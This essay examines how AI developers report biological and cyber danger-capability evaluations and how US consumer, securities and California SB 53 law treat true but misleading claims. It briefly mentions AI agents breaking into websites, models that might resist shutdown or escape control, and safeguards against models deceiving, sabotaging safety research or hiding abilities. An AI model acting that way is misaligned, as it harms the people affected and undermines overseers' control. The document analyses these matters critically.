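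The trial has other limits that a developer quoting it should mention. The participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which probably made the work easier than it would be for a real novice. Forty percent of the AI group never showed the models a picture of their work, so people with more practice might have benefited more. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate "worst-case frontier risk". They received part of their funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. They consulted the Forum when designing the trial, but it had no authority over the design.

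### Do the results support the verdicts?

Stein-Perlman argues that developers usually don't explain why their results indicate safety, even when the results look alarming. OpenAI reported four biology tests for o3. The model scored so high on one that OpenAI called it nearly saturated, and it matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, but didn't explain what result would have shown that they already could.

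Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have dangerous abilities of this kind because the model did not "consistently or completely" help with the hardest stages. DeepMind published the model's scores on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* later added experts' scores from other sources. Gemini outscored the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test. DeepMind's conclusion may still have been right, but few people who saw the experts' scores would have found it obvious.

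Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4 might be dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards and that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 was not. It repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet was less capable than Opus. But as Stein-Perlman objects, Sonnet could be less capable than Opus and still have reached the danger threshold. He also noticed that Anthropic reused a set of biology tests for Claude 4 without mentioning that it had earlier described them as too easy to rule out danger.

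The trial by Hong and colleagues is relevant to this dispute because its participants could use o3, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and the Gemini 2.5 models. These models did extremely well on written tests, yet novices who used them had no clear advantage in the laboratory. Beating experts on an exam is therefore weaker evidence of danger from novices than Stein-Perlman's examples might suggest. The developers could have argued in 2025 that a high score doesn't necessarily mean practical help. But Stein-Perlman's complaint is that they left this argument out, and a later trial doesn't make their reports more informative to the people who read them at the time. The trial is also too small to confirm that the verdicts were correct.

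Developers have some good reasons for withholding detail. A sample question or a description of how they elicited a model's best performance might help an attacker. If test questions become public, later models may learn the answers in training. Some methods are also commercially valuable. A missing detail may also be an oversight, because developers often write their reports quickly, shortly before a release.

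These reasons justify keeping questions and methods secret, but they are much less convincing as reasons to hide pass marks. An attacker learns very little from knowing that a score above 80% would have reversed the developer's verdict. A better objection to publishing pass marks is that developers weigh many kinds of evidence together, and a rigid pass mark might force a bad decision. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* proposes that developers publish the pattern of results they would find worrying and remain free to revise it. Readers could then see when a developer had changed its mind and ask why.

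### STREAM and the reports of spring 2025

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard that also covers human baselines, sets criteria for reporting much of what Stein-Perlman found missing. Researchers from METR, Stanford and other organisations published it in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts, some of them from AI companies. It lists 28 criteria in six groups, which range from the threat that a test is meant to detect to the interpretation of the results. At most 23 criteria apply to any one test, because some apply only to tests marked by people and others only to tests marked by a model.

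The standard allows a developer to withhold details that can't be published safely, but the developer should show them to an independent body, such as a government's AI security institute, and print that body's statement in the report. This gives readers some assurance that someone with no commercial stake in the model has seen the missing details. Readers also need to know who that body is. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most existing evaluation reports omit the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model.

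*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* applied STREAM to the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were only partly met, and seven were not met by any. The reports met fewer criteria for individual tests. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

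| What a reader needs to know | What the three reports provided |
|---|---|
| What the questions are like | no example questions |
| How the developer got the model's best performance | no full description |
| How experts did on a virology test in all three reports | OpenAI and Anthropic gave scores, Google did not |
| The margin of error on that test | Google gave one, OpenAI and Anthropic did not |
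| What result would have changed the verdict | no concrete statement |

The virology test shows how a missing detail can mislead. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59%, so readers would naturally conclude that the newer model was no better at such problems. OpenAI used a format in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models on a harder format that required them to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier format may have been too easy to separate them. OpenAI did state which format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended one, so OpenAI was hardly concealing anything, but a sentence on what the easier format might miss would have helped.

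These scores call for some caution. The three people who applied STREAM had also helped write it, although they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. One of them, Luca Righetti, was also a senior author of the laboratory trial. The developers had published their reports before the standard existed, and all three reports were among the most detailed available. A high score also wouldn't mean that a model was safe, since STREAM covers how fully a developer describes its tests, not how good the tests are.

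### How Anthropic words its findings on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's September 2026 findings on Claude Opus 5.5 show how much the wording of these verdicts has developed. For CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, Anthropic writes in its summary of the system card that Opus 5.5 is about as capable as earlier models it had "conservatively treated" as able to help people with basic technical backgrounds. It therefore treats Opus 5.5 the same way and applies matching safeguards, without claiming to have measured whether the model crosses the threshold.

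This is a precautionary decision about safeguards, but a hurried reader could mistake it for a finding that Opus 5.5 can help amateurs make weapons. Anthropic is clearer on this point in its summary for Claude Mythos 5.1, another model released that month, where it writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes" the threshold. Readers could make the same mistake about the models that, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released with extra safeguards in 2025. Testing "could not rule out" that those models would help novices, but it did not show that they would.

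Anthropic concludes that Opus 5.5 does not cross CB-2, the threshold for new weapons. Its reasons are that the model performed about as well as Mythos 5.1 and that experts who probed it found it still had the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Opus 5.5 struggled to generate new ideas and sometimes misrepresented scientific papers because it relied on their abstracts. It also made mistakes that users without the relevant expertise didn't notice. Anthropic argues that these weaknesses prevent the model from replacing scarce experts.

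Stein-Perlman asked for this kind of explanation in 2025, and it improves on listing scores and declaring the model safe because readers can see what would change the verdict. But the summary gives no numbers for the experts' findings, and outsiders can't rerun their work as they could a public benchmark. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment, noted how much the verdict on that model depended on labor-intensive evaluations. As far as MCNAIR knew, Anthropic had last introduced a new automated test for CB-2 in May.

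The summary also leaves out a caveat from June, when Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 does modestly better than Mythos 5 on automated tests of this ability, and that Opus 5.5 performs about as well as Mythos 5.1. Unless something else has changed, the June warning should also apply to Opus 5.5 without its safeguards. Anthropic seems to take the risk seriously, since it restricts Opus 5.5's help with some biology research that people could use for good or harm. But someone who reads only that the model "does not cross the threshold for novel weapons capabilities" can't tell from this that a model below that threshold can still significantly help an attacker.

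Several other verdicts depend on this one. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5.5 was below its higher thresholds because it is less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests. It then reached the same verdict on Claude Haiku 5.5, which it judged to be well below Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 in this area. This reasoning is sounder than the comparison Stein-Perlman criticised in 2025. A model weaker than one below a threshold should also be below it, but a model weaker than one above a threshold could be on either side. However, if the experts were wrong about Mythos 5.1, Anthropic may be wrong about all four models. A weaker model also may not be weaker at everything. Anthropic disclosed that Haiku did better than Mythos 5.1 on one part of one biology test, and explained why it was not worried about this result.

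Anthropic also used a milder hedge in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5. It describes the help the model would give to would-be attackers as "limited", and immediately adds in brackets that this is uncertain. A journalist would find it hard to quote the sentence without the caveat.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the opposite exaggeration

Developers can also make a model seem more dangerous than it is. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because it could find and exploit flaws in software. In a test based on the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview turned flaws into fully working attacks 72% of the time, compared with about 1% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, a result that attracted particular attention.

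Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on an imitation of Firefox that lacked some of the browser's important defences, but readers could easily conclude from the 72% success rate that the model can break into Firefox itself that often. The rate also counts successful attempts, not different flaws, so a model that used the same flaw in a hundred attempts would score a hundred successes. Mythos Preview nearly always relied on the same two flaws, which Firefox's developers have since fixed. When Anthropic removed those two from the test, the rate of full success fell to 4.4%.

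Anthropic published the lower figure itself, but some commentators repeated only the 1% and the 72%. Those two figures still show that Mythos Preview was a large advance on Opus 4.6, because both models faced the same test. Picking out the most useful flaws is also a valuable skill for an attacker, who needs only one that works. But readers who took 72% as the model's chance of defeating the browser on their own computers were wrong.

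Critics called the announcement hype. They pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and that most outsiders couldn't test a model it hadn't released. Some suspected that the model wasn't ready. Critics also cited an independent analysis in which much smaller models that anyone can download found many of the same flaws. How far this undermines Anthropic's claims depends on how the smaller models found the flaws, because recognising a flaw in a short, preselected piece of code is much easier than searching an entire program for one.

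Defenders replied that companies don't usually advertise a product by warning that it could be extremely dangerous, or by publishing long documents that admit their own mistakes. This is a fair point about most products, but a warning about an AI model's hacking ability is also a claim about how capable the model is. That claim may attract buyers and investors, so a company can benefit from the warning even if it sincerely wants to warn people.

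Later results make it unlikely that the advance was only hype, though Anthropic reported these too. On tests of skills such as exploiting flaws, Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview must therefore have been well ahead of Opus 4.8, which came out later.

A benchmark score also depends on who checks the successes. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported results on ExploitGym, a public benchmark in which models try to turn known flaws into working attacks. A model proves that it has succeeded by retrieving a secret password, which is hard to fake. But it may have used a different flaw from the one in the task, so a second check decides whether the success counts. Anthropic disclosed that the model being tested always did this second check itself. Errors in the check could make a model look more or less dangerous than it is, and readers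 would need a sample of human checks to know which.

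## How the law treats statements that are true but misleading

A company can break American law by making a true statement that misleads people. Consumer law protects buyers from such statements, securities law protects investors, and a California law, SB 53, applies to what AI developers tell anyone about catastrophic risks. All three resemble De Winter and Kosolosky's definition, under which a true statement is deceptive if its audience legitimately infers something false from it. But each law adds its own conditions, which many misleading claims about AI models don't meet.

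### Consumer law and the reasonable buyer

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, published its test for deception in 1983. As the FTC (2016) later restated it, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably under the circumstances. It is material if it would probably affect what consumers do or decide about a product. The 1983 statement lists "inaccurate or incomplete information" among the FTC's concerns, so an advertisement can be deceptive because of what it leaves out.

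Intent is not part of the test. The FTC also doesn't have to find anyone who believed the advertisement, according to F&I and Showroom, a trade magazine for car dealers. The magazine describes the reasonable consumer as neither the smartest person nor the dumbest.

"Reasonable" serves much the same purpose here as "legitimate" does in De Winter and Kosolosky's definition, since both exclude absurd inferences. The main difference is that the FTC also requires materiality. When Anthropic printed 70.7% for a result that was 70.6%, the statement was deceptive on De Winter and Kosolosky's definition simply because it was false. The FTC would ignore the error because nobody chooses a model over a tenth of a point. The FTC also has to decide whether a footnote is enough to keep a claim from being deceptive, whereas De Winter and Kosolosky can say that the footnote makes the claim somewhat less deceptive.

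The FTC applied its test to an AI accuracy score in 2025. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate and claimed to have developed it using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to Inside Global Tech's (2025) summary of the FTC's complaint, the company had trained the tool only on academic abstracts and text from ChatGPT. The National Law Review reports that independent testing found the tool 53% accurate on general-purpose writing, which the FTC compared to a coin toss.

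Workado settled, and the FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The order bars Workado from advertising the accuracy of its detection products unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" for its claims. This goes beyond De Winter and Kosolosky's definition, because even a true claim would break the order if Workado lacked that evidence. It is closer to John's complaint about scientists whose claims go beyond their evidence, though the FTC doesn't consider motive.

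Workado is a fairly easy case, because the FTC alleged the company made false statements about both accuracy and training. A harder case would be a company that truthfully advertised 98% accuracy on academic abstracts to customers who wanted to check blog posts. The FTC's test could cover that too if the customers were likely to assume the score applied to their own texts. But it is still unclear how much evidence a company needs to support such a score. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standards for AI performance claims are still developing and will probably require information about how the company trained and tested the model.

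### A hallucination rate with no definition

States have their own consumer laws. In 2024, the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts summaries of patients' records. At least four major Texas hospitals used the software. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces advertised its rate of "critical" hallucinations as below 0.001% and its rate of "severe" ones as below one in 100,000, which is the same number. A hallucination is a false or misleading statement that an AI model produces.

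A hospital can't interpret either rate without knowing what Pieces counted. The company had announced that its software wrote more than 5.4 million summaries. If one summary in 100,000 contained a severe error, 54 summaries would have one. If the rate instead applied to individual statements, and each summary contained 50 of them, there would be about 2,700 severe errors. Both figures fit the advertised rate. The hospital would also need to know which errors Pieces called "severe".

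Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains that the settlement requires Pieces to clearly and conspicuously disclose what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. Disclosure puts the caveat beside the claim, where De Winter and Kosolosky think it helps most.

No court decided whether the advertised rates were wrong. Paxton called them "likely inaccurate", but Pieces denied any wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its rate accurately. The agreement lasts five years, and Healthcare Dive reports that, according to Pieces, it was not a financial settlement.

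### Half-truths and silence in securities law

Investors who think a company has misled them often sue under Rule 10b-5(b), a federal rule against securities fraud. The rule bans untrue statements of material fact. It also bans leaving out a material fact when the omission makes what the company did say misleading.

In Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners, the Supreme Court decided how far the second ban goes. Moab, an investor, complained that Macquarie had concealed how a new shipping regulation would affect a subsidiary's business. Moab argued that another rule, Item 303, required Macquarie to disclose this. In April 2024, the Court held unanimously that breaking Item 303 isn't enough for a private lawsuit under Rule 10b-5(b). Justia's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P* (2024) summarises Rule 10b-5(b) as covering half-truths but not pure omissions.

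The Supreme Court describes half-truths as statements that tell "the truth only so far as it goes" and omit critical qualifying information (quoted in Baker and Dikkers, *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab*, 2024). In a pure omission, the speaker stays silent and nothing about the situation gives "any particular meaning to that silence" (quoted in Cleary Gottlieb, *Supreme Court Rejects Private Cause of Action for "Pure Omissions"*).

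Suppose an AI company tests its new model on 20 benchmarks and loses to its closest rival on 12. If it publishes nothing about the model's performance, that is a pure omission. If it announces that the model beat its rival on eight benchmarks, the statement is true, but an investor could call it a half-truth because it leaves out the 12 losses. A company therefore takes on more legal risk by publishing a flattering selection than by publishing nothing.

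The Court's definition leaves some room for silence that has meaning, as when John's epidemiologist stays out of a debate about a vaccine. An investor could argue that when a developer has reported the same safety test for every previous model, omitting it for the next one implies that nothing has changed. It would probably be easier to argue that the system card was a half-truth, since the developer did publish something.

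Rule 10b-5(b) differs most from De Winter and Kosolosky's definition on intent. The Texas Lawbook describes the claim as "scienter-based", meaning the investor must show that the company intended to mislead or, in most courts, was at least reckless. When a document has many authors, an investor may struggle to show that any one of them had the required state of mind, even if the document is misleading.

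Companies face a stricter rule in the registration statement they file before selling shares to the public. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the company left out a material fact it was required to include, and they don't have to prove intent. This rule became relevant to AI laboratories on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed its registration statement. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, nearly a third of the filing's 335 pages concern risks, including models that might "resist shutdown".

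A long list of warnings makes it harder for investors to claim later that they didn't know, but it doesn't settle whether the overall impression is right. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the filing downplays the danger from AI and tries to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. A warning can also be true but misleading, as when a company tells investors its models "may" fall behind a rival's although its own tests show that they already have.

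### Which benchmark claims are material

A misleading benchmark claim breaks these rules only if it is material, meaning that it matters to somebody's decision. The FTC asks whether the claim would affect a consumer's choice. Under securities law, the test is whether a reasonable investor would be substantially likely to consider it important. A precise score that compares named models on work that customers pay for is more likely to be material than a score on a puzzle game.

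The size of an error matters less than whether it could change someone's decision. xAI's chart put Grok 3 ahead of o3-mini-high, but the order reversed when each model had one attempt. A buyer who wanted a model for mathematics might have chosen differently if she had known. OpenAI's table more than doubled GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3, but Astra was still well ahead when both used the same harness. A buyer comparing the two models would have made the same choice, so OpenAI could argue that the error wasn't material to her. It might still be material to an investor estimating how far ahead OpenAI was.

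Courts also dismiss lawsuits over statements that are too vague for anyone to rely on, which lawyers call puffery. Mondaq's *Not Just Copyright Litigation* describes a California case in which investors accused a software company of exaggerating its AI capabilities. The court dismissed the case because the statements were either puffery or predictions that came with adequate warnings. "We feel good about our ability to compete" was too general to create any particular impression. The company's statement that it already had 14 AI features available also failed to support the lawsuit, so including a number doesn't guarantee that a statement is actionable.

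By this standard, xAI's "world's smartest AI" and OpenAI's "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" are probably sales talk. The law therefore tends to be most lenient about the most widely read sentence. This leniency is reasonable because most adults discount slogans, which makes inferences from them less legitimate. But a slogan above a table of forty benchmarks looks like a summary of evidence, so readers can more reasonably believe it there than on a billboard.

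Investors are suing over AI claims more often. Legal 500's *When AI Hype Meets The Courtroom* (2026) cites Cornerstone Research's counts of seven AI-related securities class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024, 16 in 2025, and 15 in the first half of 2026. The main complaints are that companies exaggerated how much AI they use, hid the costs of adopting it, misled investors about spending on infrastructure, or used AI announcements to raise their share price. None of these complaints is about benchmark scores. The closest example is a pension fund's lawsuit against Apple, which alleges that the company promoted a smarter version of Siri before it had a working one.

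Under the Supreme Court's ruling, investors can't sue over pure omissions under Rule 10b-5(b), but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can still enforce Item 303. Legal 500 cites a Bloomberg Law report that the SEC has stepped back from cases about exaggerated AI claims. If so, companies face less risk of enforcement over pure omissions.

### California's rule on catastrophic risk

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as large and have extra duties.

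The main prohibition in California's SB 53 covers any "materially false or misleading statement" by a developer about the catastrophic risks of its frontier models or how it manages those risks (*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*). This applies to all frontier developers, while a similar ban on misleading statements about following the company's own safety framework applies only to large ones (WSGR Data Advisor, 2025). The law exempts statements made "in good faith" that were "reasonable under the circumstances".

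*California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The model would have to contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It would also have to do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A misleading coding score falls outside this definition, but a verdict that a model hasn't reached a danger threshold for biological weapons could fall within it.

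SB 53 comes closer to De Winter and Kosolosky's definition than securities law does, because it covers misleading statements to any audience and doesn't require anyone to have bought anything. Its exception makes the speaker's state of mind partly relevant again, since it protects a developer only if the developer was sincere and the statement was reasonable. A developer that wanted to mislead therefore gets no protection, even if it could defend the statement as reasonable.

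Suppose a developer cited the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues and wrote that AI models don't help novices with biology. The developer might sincerely believe this, but the trial was too small to rule out a considerable benefit, so a regulator could doubt that the statement was reasonable. Writing that the trial "found no significant difference" would be easier to defend, although many readers would still conclude that the models don't help.

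Legislators added the exception late in the process. A California Assembly analysis lists it among the amendments, along with a cut in the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Even the original maximum would have been small for companies that make billions of dollars a year.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reports that the model had reached the "high risk" threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. The group argued that at this level the framework required safeguards against the model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

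OpenAI replied that it was complying with the law and that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have done so before the release. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is", since companies largely choose their own safety plans.

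The complaint is mainly about whether OpenAI followed its framework. The ban on misleading statements would matter if OpenAI had claimed to be following the framework, and the case would then probably depend on the exception. The ambiguous wording that OpenAI admitted to makes its interpretation easier to defend as reasonable, but readers may also have expected safeguards that OpenAI didn't think it had promised. If developers benefit from every ambiguity in their own policies, they have little reason to make them clear.

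The outcome is unknown. California's attorney general enforces the law, and a representative told Fortune that the office couldn't confirm or deny any investigation.

### Investigations and lawsuits in 2026

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating AI companies. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the inquiry concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers. The inquiry followed several incidents in which AI agents broke into websites or other systems. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, first reported that the agency had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic two weeks later.

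Those demands could also bear on misleading claims. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the FTC asked for marketing materials as well as documents about incidents and safeguards, so it could compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) adds that the inquiry includes METR, the independent tester, and that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. By early November the FTC had announced no action against either company, and an investigation doesn't mean a company broke the law.

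Several states have sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June, and the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* alleges that the company concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings. Eight more states filed separate lawsuits on 14 October. According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, they allege that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people without adequately disclosing its dangers. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that it would keep improving its protections. All of these allegations concern a product's safety for its users, and a court could decide them without considering benchmark scores.

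### What the rules leave out

Consumer law gives researchers little protection. The FTC's 2016 policy covers only commercial speech, and a technical paper that reports an unfair comparison may not count as an advertisement, though a product page with the same comparison would. A researcher who wastes six months building on an exaggerated result may have no legal claim, even though her inference was as reasonable as a customer's. SB 53 would help her only if the result concerned catastrophic risk.

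Free models create a similar gap. Meta let people download Llama 4 Maverick without paying, so anyone who chose it because of the 1417 leaderboard score lost only time and computing. The FTC might still have a case, because its law covers deception "in or affecting commerce" and Meta was competing with companies that charge. But users with small losses seldom sue, so they depend on a regulator to act. SB 53 makes no exception for free models, but an inflated score for pleasant conversation has nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

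Claims are hardest to police when nobody outside the company can see what it left out. If a developer runs 30 benchmarks and publishes only the 15 it won, the table may well be a half-truth, and a deceptive omission under the FTC's test. But investors and customers can't complain about the other 15 unless they know about them. Regulators can demand internal documents, as the FTC did in October, though they usually need a reason to start looking.

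Employees may be the only people who can supply that reason. SB 53 protects certain employees who report a violation to the attorney general. Large developers must also give them a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company, according to the bill's summary in California Legislature's *SB 53*. An employee who knew that a developer had left an alarming weapons test out of its system card could use these protections, but probably not one who knew that it had hidden 15 poor coding scores, because those scores don't concern catastrophic risk. Legislators removed contractors from the protections before the bill passed, even though AI companies often hire outside specialists to run their most sensitive tests.
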